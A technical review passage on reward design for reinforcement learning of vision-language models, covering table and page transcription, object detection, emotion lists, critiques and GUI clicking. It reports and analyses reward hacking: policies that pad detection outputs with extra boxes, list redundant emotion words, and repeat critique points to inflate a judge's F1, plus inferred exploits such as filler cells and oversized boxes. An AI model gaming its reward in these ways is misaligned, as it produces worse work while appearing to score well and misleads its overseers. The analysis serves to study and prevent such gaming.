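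The thresholds turn two graded scores into binary ones. This removes the incentive to pursue tiny score gains near the top of the scale, which GRPO would otherwise magnify. Binary scores do not necessarily make the reward sparse. On complex tables, the fine-tuned model's averages were close to the thresholds (0.58 for image similarity and 0.905 for structure), so many groups probably contained both passes and failures.

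Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1.2 million tables and then used GRPO on 5,936 complex ones. The 3-billion-parameter model had these scores on 361 complex test tables:

| Reward | Image similarity | TEDS | Structure-only TEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 0.581 | 0.848 | 0.905 |
| Structure | 0.593 | 0.861 | 0.916 |
| Image | 0.606 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Both | 0.615 | 0.867 | 0.922 |

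Each reward improved the measure that the other one used, and both improved full TEDS, which neither used directly. A policy that had gamed one formula would probably not show this pattern. There was also a human evaluation, which is rare in this work. People compared the rendered tables of four systems on 200 examples and chose the one closest to the original. They chose the model trained with both rewards 149 times and the supervised model 113 times, apparently counting ties, since the total exceeds 200. However, they judged visual similarity and may not have checked every number.

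The reward is weakest at checking exact numbers, because structure-only TEDS ignores text and one wrong digit changes very few pixels. Once a table passes both thresholds, correcting the digit adds no reward. Huang and colleagues did not report that their policy became less accurate with numbers, and the rise in TEDS suggests that it did not.

When Yang and colleagues rebuilt this reward for their own tables, the smaller model reached 40.4% overall fidelity, only 0.6 points above supervised training. This comparison may understate the method, because Huang and colleagues trained on complex tables that lay close to their thresholds, while Yang and colleagues used a random sample, in which more groups may have all passed or all failed.

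### Learned judges and questions

A reward can also work without a reference table, so unlabelled images can be used for training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MonkeyOCR v1.5 Technical Report*, trained a VLM as a judge that takes the original image, the model's output and a rendering of that output, and predicts whether the output is correct. They trained the judge on correct tables paired with deliberately damaged versions and with the fine-tuned model's own mistakes. The judge has a similar purpose to Visual-ERM but gives an overall verdict instead of a list of errors.

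Rendering removes the penalty for harmless differences in notation, but the judge may overlook small errors in the text. *DocPO* (2026) says the judge prioritizes visual structure over exact characters. The judge was trained on the mistakes of an earlier model, so it may also miss new kinds of mistakes the policy develops during training, and unlabelled images have no reference that would expose them. These risks are inferences that the published results neither confirm nor rule out. On a set of complex tables, MonkeyOCR v1.5 scored 90.9 and a rival system, PaddleOCR-VL, scored 81.7. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for their reward, but the two systems differ in many other ways, and their report gives no result for MonkeyOCR v1.5 without reinforcement learning.

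In a controlled comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the TEDS content reward with verdicts from a visual judge, the large general-purpose VLM Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Average TEDS on the public benchmarks fell from 91.3 to 90.5. The judge increased training time by 14.7%, while the frozen reader increased it by 7.4%. This counts against using a judge that hasn't been trained on table errors for fine detail, but one that has, like the judge in MonkeyOCR v1.5, might do better.

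*TRivia* (2025) bases the reward on whether a separate language model can correctly answer questions about the table using only the transcription, without seeing the image. If the policy swaps the headings 2023 and 2024 in the sales table, a question about North's sales in 2024 will get the wrong answer, although TEDS barely penalises the error. Harmless differences in markup should not lower the reward.

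The reward can detect only errors that affect an answer. Li and colleagues object that questions test local regions, not the whole table's structure. A policy could leave out a row that no question mentions, or write an untidy list that still lets a capable language model work out the answers. That language model might also use general knowledge to repair a garbled heading. These exploits are again inferred.

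StrucTab's benchmark results can't show which reward is better. StrucTab averaged 88.8 TEDS across the four test sets, compared with 80.9 for TRivia's 3-billion-parameter model, but it had already reached 85.9 before reinforcement learning.

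## Whole pages: edit distance, sharpened scores and unit tests

A document page mixes paragraphs, headings, formulas and tables, and a transcription also has to put them in an order that a reader can follow. The simplest reward ignores these differences and compares the whole transcription with the reference as two strings of characters:

reward = 1 − D / max(N, M)

Here D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and N and M are the lengths of the texts. So the reward is 1 minus the normalised edit distance, the same measure that TEDS applies to the text of individual cells.

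This score takes little compute, and two different attempts rarely tie, so GRPO nearly always has a training signal. But the score counts how many characters differ, regardless of how much the difference matters. On a page of 3,000 characters, copying an interest rate of 2.0% as 0.2% changes two characters and lowers the score by 0.0007. Moving a 200-character caption from one side of a long paragraph to the other lowers it by about 0.13, because correcting the move means deleting the caption in one place and inserting it in another. A reader would accept the caption in either place. Like TEDS, the score also favours guessing at text over leaving it out.

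### Paragraph counts and reading order

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Parser*, added two terms to text similarity. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to turn page images into Markdown, using GRPO with eight outputs per page on 43,000 documents. To score an output, a program splits it into paragraphs and pairs them with the reference paragraphs so that the pairs match as well as possible. The reward is the sum of three scores, each at most 1:

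- Text similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance, averaged over the pairs.
- Paragraph count is 1 − |P − R| / R, where P is the number of paragraphs in the output and R the number in the reference.
- Reading order is 1 − I / (R(R − 1)/2), where I is the number of pairs of paragraphs that appear in the wrong order relative to each other. The divisor is the number of pairs on the page.

The count term can outweigh the text term. Suppose a page has ten equally long paragraphs. One attempt copies every character correctly but merges the paragraphs in pairs. It gets 0.5 for count because it has five paragraphs instead of ten, 0.5 for text because each merged paragraph matches only half of its own length, and 1 for order, for a total of 2.0. Another attempt has all ten paragraphs in order but gets half the characters in each wrong. It gets 0.5 for text and 1 each for count and order, for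 a total of 2.5. The unreadable page therefore scores higher than one whose only errors are five missing paragraph breaks. The paper also prints a formula that measures text similarity over the whole output, under which the two attempts tie at about 2.5. Under either version, an empty page gets 1 point for order because it has no paragraphs in the wrong order.

These cases follow from the formulas, and Wang and colleagues don't report a policy that exploited them. The count term affects training only when the attempts in a group divide the page differently.

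The ablations suggest that the term helped. These are edit distances on OmniDocBench, where lower is better:

| Training | English pages | Chinese pages | Text on nine page types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.265 | 0.183 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.159 |
| Text similarity reward | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.156 |
| Text and paragraph count | 0.159 | 0.200 | 0.112 |
| Text, count and order | 0.141 | 0.197 | 0.104 |
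| Fine-tuning, then all three | 0.163 | 0.195 | 0.092 |

Adding the count term lowered the text error on the nine page types by 28%, although the term does not measure whether the words are right. A policy that gamed the count would probably have produced worse text. Part of the improvement may come from the benchmark, which compares pages element by element, so a page with the right breaks is easier to match.

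All these figures are edit distances, which the reward also measures. olmOCRBench is a better check because it tests whether particular facts about a page are right, such as whether a sentence appears exactly. Infinity-Parser passed 82.5% of the tests and Qwen2.5-VL passed 65.5%, so the improvement is not confined to the training metric.

### A separate rule for each kind of element

*DocPO*, from Tencent, scored cropped pieces of pages rather than whole pages. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 490,000 pages and then ran GRPO on 612,000 crops, each containing a block of text, a table or a formula. For text, the reward is 1 minus the normalised edit distance. Tables and formulas have their own reward rules.

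For tables, the team changed how TEDS weights errors. Inserting or deleting a node, or changing a cell's span, adds 2 to the edit distance, while an error in a cell's content adds at most 1. In the sales table used earlier, leaving out the South row now scores 0.43 instead of 0.71. A blank grid still scores 0.36, because its errors are all in content.

The heavier costs also increase the reward for filler. Writing the South row with three empty cells scores 0.79 under either set of costs. That beats leaving the row out by 0.07 with ordinary TEDS and by 0.36 with the heavier costs, and invented figures could score higher still. Because the divisor is unchanged, the formula can also give negative scores, such as −0.14 for a copy with only the heading row. The paper states that all its scores lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that the program raises negative scores to 0. If so, all attempts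 that miss half or more of the table's nodes would tie at 0.

The reward for a formula is

R = V × (0.8 E + 0.2 T)

where V is 1 if the LaTeX compiles and 0 if it does not, E is 1 if a language model judges the formula equivalent to the reference, and T is 1 minus the normalised edit distance. V is a validity gate: when it is 0, the rest of the formula makes no difference. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, agreed with human labels on 195 of 200 pairs.

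Suppose one attempt is correct but uses different notation, giving a T of 0.6, and another matches except for a wrong sign, giving a T of 0.98. The correct formula gets 0.92 and the wrong one about 0.20, whereas edit distance alone would rank the wrong one higher.

The team tested each reward on OmniDocBench and on DocElemHard, their own collection of difficult pieces, including 998 tables and 480 formulas. They scored tables with TEDS and formulas with character detection matching (CDM), which compares the characters of the rendered formulas.

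| Training | Tables, OmniDocBench | Tables, hard | Formulas, OmniDocBench | Formulas, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 89.30 | 83.20 | 92.61 | 86.69 |
| String edit distance | 90.05 | 86.01 | 92.86 | 85.89 |
| Weighted TEDS or formula rule | 91.70 | 87.21 | 93.93 | 87.69 |
| The same, sharpened | 93.01 | 90.60 | 94.70 | 92.88 |

Using string distance as the reward improved scores on tables but lowered the score on hard formulas by 0.8 points. A drop that small on 480 formulas could be chance, though one would expect a drop from a reward that penalises equivalent notation.

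The formula gate seems to matter. Without it, the formula score fell to 92.93 on OmniDocBench, removing most of the gain over supervised training, and to 86.61 on the hard set, removing all of it. The effect of the heavier table penalties is unclear because the team did not train a model on ordinary TEDS for comparison.

Formulas also provide the best evidence about gaming, because they are tested with CDM, which is not part of the reward. Tables and text have no independent measure, since their test scores are calculated much like the rewards. The paper lists gaming as a possible limitation but describes no case of it.

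### Raising the score to a power

The last row of that table adds *DocPO*'s main proposal. Late in training, most attempts are nearly correct and their scores differ by only a few hundredths. The team argues that this gives GRPO too weak a signal. They therefore replace each score M with M^γ and let the power γ grow during training:

γ = 1 + 8 × (1 − exp(−s / τ))

where s is the training step and τ is about half the total number of steps. This takes γ from 1 at the start to about 6 halfway and 8 at the end. A further adjustment shortens τ, and so speeds up the growth, when recent rewards vary widely. At a power of 8, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.92 and a score of 0.96 becomes 0.72, so the gap between them grows from 0.03 to 0.20.

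GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, however, so a larger gap does not by itself produce a larger update. What matters is whether the spacing of the scores changes relative to the spread of the group. It does when one attempt is much worse than the others:

| Score | Advantage at power 1 | Reward at power 8 | Advantage at power 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.73 | 0.004 | −1.70 |
| 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
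| 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

At power 1, the bad attempt makes the standard deviation so large that GRPO gives the other three nearly equal advantages. At power 8, the advantage gap between the best two grows from 0.05 to 0.20, and the attempt that scored 0.96 loses nearly half its advantage.

Sharpening changes little when all four scores are close. With scores of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the gap between the best two advantages is 0.89 at power 1 and 0.96 at power 8. If a group contains only two different scores, sharpening has no effect. So the argument about weak signals does not hold for a group of nearly correct attempts, because GRPO already magnifies their differences to full strength. According to the paper's supplement, its proofs concern rewards before normalisation and do not guarantee larger advantages afterwards.

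Sharpening also leaves the order of the attempts unchanged, so it cannot correct a metric that ranks a wrong table above a right one. It doesn't stop GRPO from reinforcing the best of several bad attempts either. In the earlier group with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, sharpening raises the best attempt's advantage from 1.67 to 1.73.

Sharpening nonetheless improved every column of the results table. The normalised edit distance on OmniDocBench's text fell from 0.0238 to 0.0125, and TEDS on WikiTableSet, another table benchmark, rose from 92.1 to 95.8. In the table experiment, the sharpened run reached a TEDS of 91.0 after about 587 steps, while the ordinary run took about 1,070.

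The gains were largest on the hard set, at 3.4 points for tables and 5.2 for formulas. The arithmetic may explain this, since difficult pieces are more likely to produce groups that mix failures with near successes, but the paper does not report how common such groups were.

Whether the power has to grow is less certain. Fixed powers of 2, 4 and 8 gave table scores of 92.1, 91.9 and 92.3, compared with 91.70 for no sharpening and 93.01 for the full schedule. Each score seems to come from a single run, and the dip at 4 suggests that differences of a few tenths could be due to chance.

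Another comparison, on 80,000 samples, supports the idea that spacing matters. Replacing each score with its rank in the group, which spaces the rewards evenly, gave an overall score of 88.32, compared with 92.18 for the growing power.

### Pages as sets of tests

Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *olmOCR 2*, built a reward that does not use edit distance. They argue that it gives different scores to equally correct pages, such as two pages that place a floating caption differently, and that a better score does not always mean a more correct page.

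*The OLMOCR Project* (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026) illustrates both complaints with two transcriptions of a small table. One applies bold to each cell instead of the whole row. It looks identical to the original but has an edit distance of 32.08. The other puts a model's score in the column for model size but has an edit distance of only 3.70.

Their reward uses small pass-or-fail tests instead, like the unit tests that programmers write for software. A test can check that:

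- a certain phrase appears exactly as printed
- a page number, header or footer does not appear
- one passage comes before another
- a table cell with a certain value is next to another with a certain value
- a formula looks the same as the original when a program renders it
- the output contains no long repetitions or characters from the wrong language

Writing tests by hand took hours, so the team automated it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote real pages as HTML for about $0.12 per page. A program then rendered the HTML as an image for training and derived the tests from the same HTML. Because both came from the same HTML, the tests matched the image even if Claude had misread the original page. The process produced 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages, or about 14 per page.

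Each test is binary, and the reward for a page is the fraction of its tests that the output passes, so an output that passes four of six gets 0.67. The page's reward is therefore graded, although the paper describes it as binary and *DocPO* classifies it as binary and sparse.

The difference is large on hard pages. A policy that has an independent 80% chance of passing each of 14 tests would pass all of them in only 4% of attempts. The training also used two smaller rewards, one for ending the output properly and one for including, at the top of the output, details such as the page's language.

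Tests give no credit for near misses, so a phrase with one wrong letter fails just as a missing phrase does. They also cover only part of the page, so a wrong number in an untested cell doesn't lower the score. This gap is hard to exploit because the program chooses the cells at random and the policy has no information about which ones it chose. Over many pages, the policy scores best by reading every cell correctly.

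A gap in the tests that is the same on every page would be easier to exploit. For example, an invented paragraph could pass every test if it did not separate two tested passages or repeat itself. This is an inference from the kinds of test, not a reported case.

Poznanski and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and sampled 28 outputs per page. They trained six models with different random seeds and averaged their weights. These are the percentages of olmOCRBench tests passed:

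| Category | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning and averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 70.8 | 83.0 |
| Tables | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| Small dense print | 78.7 | 81.9 |
| Old scans with mathematics | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| Pages with several columns | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Headers and footers | 93.7 | 96.1 |
| Other old scans | 45.6 | 47.7 |
| Overall | 78.3 | 82.4 |

The overall improvement was about 4 points, with the largest gains on mathematics papers and tables, where a misplaced symbol or cell makes a test fail. In their 2026 paper, Poznanski and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with 5.3 points. Neither paper reports how much came from averaging the six models. The benchmark uses the same kinds of test as the reward, so a policy that had learned to satisfy the tests without improving the rest of the page would score well on both.

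These results also don't show that unit tests are a better reward than edit distance. Infinity-Parser, trained from the same base model on edit distance, paragraph count and order, scored 82.5% on the same benchmark, compared with 82.4% for olmOCR 2, whose margin of error is 1.1 points. The benchmark is itself made of unit tests, which might have been expected to favor olmOCR 2. But the two projects used different data and training stages, so the tie doesn't prove that the rewards are equally good. Poznanski and colleagues leave a comparison of the two kinds of reward to future work.

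*DocPO* reports a clearer ranking on cropped tables from OmniDocBench, with scores of 93.01 for its own model, 88.70 for Infinity-Parser and 87.76 for olmOCR 2. But its model trained on cropped pieces like those in the test, while the other two trained on whole pages, so the lead may come more from the training data than from the reward.

### When an invalid page gets nothing

Some page readers produce data for another program instead of text for a person. Chen, Aida and colleagues (2026), in *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader*, trained a model to describe Japanese pages in JSON, a strict format for exchanging data. For each element, the output gives a class such as heading or table, a bounding box and the contents. The reward is

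R = V × (0.45 text + 0.20 tables + 0.15 format + 0.10 boxes + 0.05 formulas + 0.05 pictures)

where each named score lies between 0 and 1. V is 0 if a program cannot parse the JSON, if the list of elements is missing, if the output stops before it is complete or if it degenerates severely. Otherwise V is 1. StrucTab's reward similarly falls to zero when a table's tags are invalid.

The gate multiplies the whole sum, so good contents cannot make up for a broken file. If validity were just another term in the sum, a page with excellent text but a missing final bracket could still earn most of the reward, even though the receiving program would reject it.

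The gate weakens the distinction between valid outputs when their group also contains invalid ones. Three valid attempts with rewards of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 would have advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If a fourth attempt is invalid and gets 0, the advantages become 0.63, 0.58, 0.52 and −1.73. GRPO then mostly discourages the invalid output and hardly distinguishes the best page from the worst valid one. If nearly every attempt is invalid, the reward becomes sparse again.

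Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by fine-tuning the model on about 25,000 pages. They then kept about 7,000 pages on which the fine-tuned model's rewards varied enough and were neither too high nor too low on average. They also measured the variation among valid outputs alone to separate differences in reading skill from differences in validity.

For outputs that pass the gate, a program pairs predicted and reference elements of the same class whose boxes overlap enough. This keeps one missing element near the top from misaligning all those below it. Each score is an average over the reference elements, with 0 for any without a match. Extra predicted elements don't directly lower the score if the page contains that class, and the paper leaves a penalty for them to future work. The picture score checks only that a description exists, so the single word "picture" would score as high as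 an accurate description of a chart.

Reinforcement learning raised the overall score on 520 synthetic Japanese pages from 86.60 to 87.67. Nearly all of the gain came from the formula score, which rose from 89.48 to 92.87 although formulas make up only 5% of the reward. Text and tables together make up 65%, but table TEDS fell from 87.50 to 87.25 and the text error barely changed, from 0.1718 to 0.1712. The average score on three benchmarks of questions about documents fell from 0.844 to 0.825.

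The weights in a reward evidently don't determine which skills improve. A different training algorithm with the same reward lowered the overall page score to 84.01. The paper has no run without the gate, so *DocPO*'s formula experiment is still the better evidence that a gate helps.

### Repetition and truncation

Models that transcribe long pages sometimes repeat a passage until they reach the length limit, and the penalty for this varies widely between rewards. Under plain edit distance, an output that copies the page correctly but continues until it is ten times as long scores 0.1, while one that stops halfway scores 0.5. Infinity-Parser's count term has no lower limit as printed, so an output with 40 paragraphs for a ten-paragraph page loses 3 points. In olmOCR 2, an output that loops can fail the repetition test and lose the reward for ending properly, but it still earns credit for the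 other tests it passes. Stockmark's gate gives 0 both to an output with a severe loop and to one missing only the last line of the page.

That strictness could encourage a policy to leave elements out on dense pages. Chen and colleagues allowed 20,480 tokens per output, up to 16,384 of them for reasoning before the JSON. A policy that reasons at length may run out of tokens on such a page and get no reward, whereas a shorter output that omits elements could finish in time and score higher. The paper does not report this happening.

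There is little evidence of how training affected repetition. Wang and colleagues show one page on which the fine-tuned model repeated text and the model trained by reinforcement learning did not. The slight drop in StrucTab's endless tables could be due to chance.

The olmOCR team made larger improvements without changing the reward. According to Poznanski and colleagues, switching the output format from JSON to the simpler YAML cut the share of pages that needed a retry from roughly 40% to about 1%. Their software also starts with nearly deterministic sampling and adds randomness each time the model fails to finish a page, which reduced the final failure rate to about 0.01%.

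## Boxes and lists: padding the answer and changing its size

A correct transcription of a table has a fixed number of cells, but a model listing the objects in a photograph or the emotions in a video has to decide how many items to write. If the score penalizes wrong items too lightly, the model can raise its score by adding more items. When the answer is a single box, the model can't add items, but it can make the box larger or smaller.

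### Extra boxes that cost nothing

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a policy exploited its reward by padding its answers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on object detection. Given an image and a set of descriptions, the model had to list a labelled box for every matching object. Each request also included one to three descriptions taken from other images, which the model had to leave out.

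The reward was average precision (AP), the usual score for object detection. For each category, a program goes through the predicted boxes from the most to the least confident. It counts a box as correct if the box's IoU with a still-unmatched true box is at least a set threshold. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. AP averages the precision over all levels of recall. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over categories, and the COCO detection benchmark's version also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

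Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and no cats, and the request mentions both animals. The model writes two accurate dog boxes, then ten dog boxes in the wrong places and twenty cat boxes. It still gets an AP of 1, for two reasons:

- COCO's code skips any category that has no true box, so the twenty cat boxes never enter the calculation. Shen and colleagues identify this as the flaw that their policy exploited.
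- The ten misplaced dog boxes come after the policy has found both dogs. Recall has already reached 100%, so nothing later in the list can lower the average.

The second reason depends on the order of the boxes. A language model gives no confidence scores, so Shen and colleagues set the confidence of every box to 1 in their evaluations, and COCO's code leaves tied boxes in the order it receives them. If the reward did the same, an extra guess at the end of a list could raise the score but never lower it. This would help explain one of the paper's examples, in which the policy repeatedly wrote the same boxes, including boxes around objects that were actually present.

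The benchmark uses the same formula but is harder to game because it pools the boxes from all its images before computing AP. Every category occurs somewhere in the pool, so a box labeled "cat" where there is no cat counts as an error.

Shen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a length factor:

reward = mAP × min(1, true boxes / predicted boxes)

In the dog example, the factor is 2/32, so the reward drops from 1 to 0.06. The COCO test left out categories with more than ten boxes, and the OVDEval benchmark uses deliberately misleading descriptions. The results below are in percent.

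| Training | COCO, mAP | COCO, precision | COCO, recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.5 |
| AP50 as reward | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| mAP as reward | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP with length factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Both plain AP rewards left the model worse than before training on all four measures. (The paper's text gives the last precision figure as 57.6, but four of its tables print 67.3.)

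The paper plots output length but does not count boxes. With AP50 as the reward, outputs grew dramatically longer, most of all in a run without the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. With the length factor, they stayed short. Each setting has one run, but the evidence for gaming is stronger here than in most of the table experiments. The formula has a known flaw, and the outputs changed in the way that flaw rewards. Results fell below the starting point and recovered when the length factor removed the incentive.

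Celebrities, logos and landmarks account for about two thirds of the gap on OVDEval between the last two rows. On celebrities alone, the score was 10.5 with plain mAP and 55.0 with the length factor. A policy that draws a box for every name in the request would do badly on such questions, which include wrong names meant to mislead it.

The padding did not help the policy find more objects. After training with plain mAP, recall was slightly lower than before, which suggests that most of the extra boxes were duplicates or were for categories absent from the image.

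A drawback of the length factor is that it discourages low-confidence boxes, because it lowers the reward as soon as the list is longer than the reference. When Shen and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model with this factor, precision rose from 57.3% to 74.0%, but recall rose only from 47.6% to 48.7%. They attribute the imbalance to the factor making models more cautious.

### What an extra guess is worth

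The same incentives apply to any list, whether it holds boxes, words or function calls. Let n be the number of true items, m the number of guesses and h the number of correct guesses. Then:

- recall = h / n
- precision = h / m
- F1 = 2h / (n + m)

Designers often use F1 to discourage both omissions and wrong items. The table below scores four answers to a question with three true items. The last two columns multiply recall and F1 by the length factor, min(1, n/m).

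| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 | Recall × factor | F1 × factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 guesses, 3 correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 guess, 1 correct | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 guesses, 1 correct | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 12 guesses, 3 correct | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Recall gives the twelve-guess answer full marks. F1 penalizes the nine wrong guesses but still ranks this answer above an answer with three guesses, one of them correct, so a model can still score higher by padding. Multiplying by the length factor reverses that ranking.

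Adding a guess raises the expected F1 if its chance of being correct exceeds h / (n + m), which is half the current F1. With three guesses and one hit, F1 is 0.33, so any guess with a better than one-in-six chance is worth adding. Going from three guesses to twelve added two hits in nine tries, or 22%, which is above that threshold. Under recall, any guess with a nonzero chance of being correct raises the expected score.

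F1 therefore discourages extra guesses least when the policy is weak. At an F1 of 0.9, an extra guess must be right more than 45% of the time to raise the expected score, but a policy that scores 0.2 can gain from guesses that are wrong nearly nine times in ten.

Recall times the length factor equals h divided by the larger of n and m. Once the list is as long as the reference, an extra guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds the list's current precision. Below that length, wrong guesses don't lower the score, so one correct guess scores the same alone as it does with two wrong ones added. F1 gives these two answers different scores, so F1 with the factor is the only column that puts all four answers in a sensible order.

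Whether the twelve-item answer is bad depends on its use. Someone who will check every item by hand may prefer a long list that contains all three true ones. The formula has to match the user's preference, because training will push the policy toward whatever the formula rewards.

### Lists of emotions

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a short video and list the person's emotions in its own words. The reference answer might be "happy" when the model writes "joyful", so the scoring program merges related words before comparing the two lists. It reduces "happier" and "happiness" to "happy", maps synonyms to one word, and then groups the results using an emotion wheel, a chart that places specific emotions under broader ones. It removes duplicate groups and computes F1 on the rest. It repeats the grouping and scoring with five different wheels and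 averages the F1 scores.

During testing, Lian and colleagues noticed that the trained model wrote long lists full of redundant emotion words. They explain that synonyms don't affect the score and that more words mean more chances to match the reference. Synonyms aren't penalised because they are merged, so three words for the same feeling count as one. But a perfect synonym can't raise the score either, so the incentive to write longer lists must come from words that might match another group on at least one wheel. If the policy's F1 is around 0.68, such a word is worth adding when it has a better than 34% chance of being right.

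Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each a factor that applies only when the list is longer than the reference. One of them is the ratio from *VLM-R1*. With three true words and twelve guesses, the factors are:

| Penalty | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 / (m − n + 1) | 0.10 |
| n / m | 0.25 |
| log n / log m | 0.44 |

When the reference has only one word, the logarithmic penalty gives any longer answer no reward, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The paper's description of this penalty as the mildest is therefore wrong in that case.

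All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, though the harshest also caused what the paper calls reward degradation. None raised the score on the 532 test videos, which was 68.39 without a penalty and 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with the three penalties, from harshest to mildest. Averaged over three runs, the penalised models scored between 67.74 and 68.05, about half a point below the unpenalised model's single run.

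The test score is the same merged F1 as the reward, so it can't reveal the padding. An engineer going by this score alone would choose the version without a penalty. In the *VLM-R1* experiment, by contrast, the benchmark penalized extra boxes, and the damage was obvious. Lian and colleagues found the padding by looking at the outputs, but they report no word counts, so its scale is unknown.

This padding is also less harmful than covering a photograph in false boxes, because a list of near-synonyms may contain nothing false, though it is tedious to read and takes longer to generate. However, on four datasets where the task is only to classify a speaker's attitude as positive or negative, the trained model scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower than an earlier model trained without reinforcement learning. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to its tendency to give subtle emotion words when a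 simple label would do.

### Critiques that multiply, then repeat

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into padding twice in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They were training a model to critique two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A model can easily earn a binary reward for the right choice by luck, and they found that even strong models often chose correctly for bad reasons. They therefore added a reward for critiques that make the same points as a human's critique. A language model extracts the points from both critiques and measures how well they match.

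The first reward was recall, the share of the human's points that also appear in the model's critique. The policy learned to write a huge number of points. Its training reward went up, but its benchmark results went down.

They switched to F1, which worked for longer, but late in training the policy began repeating the same point over and over. The outputs became very long and the critique reward rose unreasonably, while the reward for choosing the right response fell.

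An F1 computed on distinct points would not reward repetition, so the judge was probably counting copies. Suppose the human makes two points and the policy makes three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. If the policy writes the matching point five times and the judge counts each copy, precision rises to 5/7 and F1 to 0.59. Wang and colleagues used a binary reward that was 1 when F1 exceeded 0.5, so the copies in this example would raise the reward from 0 to 1. To address this, they told the judge to check for repeated arguments before scoring.

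They describe both episodes in a short appendix, without counts or scores. The account is still useful because they had compared the measures beforehand, labelling 49 critiques by hand and testing which measure best predicted the labels. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracting all the points, recall agreed with the labels on 46 of the 49, F1 on 42 and precision on 39. Recall, the best measure on existing critiques, was therefore the one that the policy gamed first. Those critiques came from models that had never been rewarded for padding, so the test could not show what would happen once padding raised the reward.

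### One box, free to change size

A model that has to find a single object can't pad its answer. For this task, Shen and colleagues used IoU as the reward and reported no gaming. On descriptions like those in training, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 90.6%. On a harder benchmark, where the model has to work out which object a question refers to, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.1%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 54.8%.

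A policy that is unsure of an object's position still gets a higher IoU reward by drawing boxes that are too large. Suppose a button is 100 pixels wide, and the policy gets its vertical position and height right but is 25 pixels off horizontally. A box of the correct width overlaps the button by 75 pixels, and together they span 125 pixels, so the IoU is 0.60. A box 150 pixels wide contains the whole button and gets 0.67, while one 50 pixels wide gets 0.50. The advantage of larger boxes disappears as the policy's aim improves, because a centred box scores highest at the correct size.

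Box size matters less for programs that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Given an instruction such as "open the settings", the program has to click on the right element. The standard benchmarks, ScreenSpot and its successors, count an answer as correct if the predicted point, or the centre of the predicted box, lies inside the element. A reward based on the same rule gives 1 to any box whose centre is inside the element, whether the box covers a few pixels or half the screen. That's harmless if the program only needs somewhere to click, but a developer who wanted to use the boxes themselves could not rely on them.

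Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *GUI-G²* that GUI-G1, a 2025 method, adds a reward that controls the size of the box. Their own method instead grades the whole screen.

### A reward shaped like a bell curve

Tang and colleagues object to binary rewards because a click that misses by one pixel scores the same as one on the far side of the screen. Their reward is the sum of two graded parts, each between 0 and 1.

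The point reward depends on how far the centre of the predicted box is from the centre of the element. If the horizontal and vertical distances are dx and dy, it is

exp(−½ × (dx² / σx² + dy² / σy²))

where σx is half the element's width and σy half its height. This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a peak of 1 at the centre of the element. Because the curve widens with the element, a miss of 20 pixels costs much more on a small icon than on a large panel.

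For a button 100 pixels wide and 40 tall, the formula gives these rewards:

| Predicted centre | Inside the button? | Binary reward | Point reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact centre | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| 49 pixels right and 19 down | yes | 1 | 0.39 |
| 51 pixels right | no | 0 | 0.59 |
| 100 pixels right | no | 0 | 0.14 |
| 200 pixels right | no | 0 | 0.0003 |

A click just beyond the button's right edge earns more than one just inside its corner, although only the click in the corner works. In a group with no better attempt, GRPO would favour the miss. This may do little harm in practice, because a click near the centre earns more than either, and a policy that aims for the centre will hit the button.

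The other part, the coverage reward, treats both boxes as bell curves and measures how much the curves overlap. Unlike the point reward, it takes the size of the predicted box into account. For the same button, with an error only in the horizontal direction, the coverage reward is:

| Predicted box | Centred | 100 pixels off | 200 pixels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the width and height | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
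| Correct size | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Double the width and height | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

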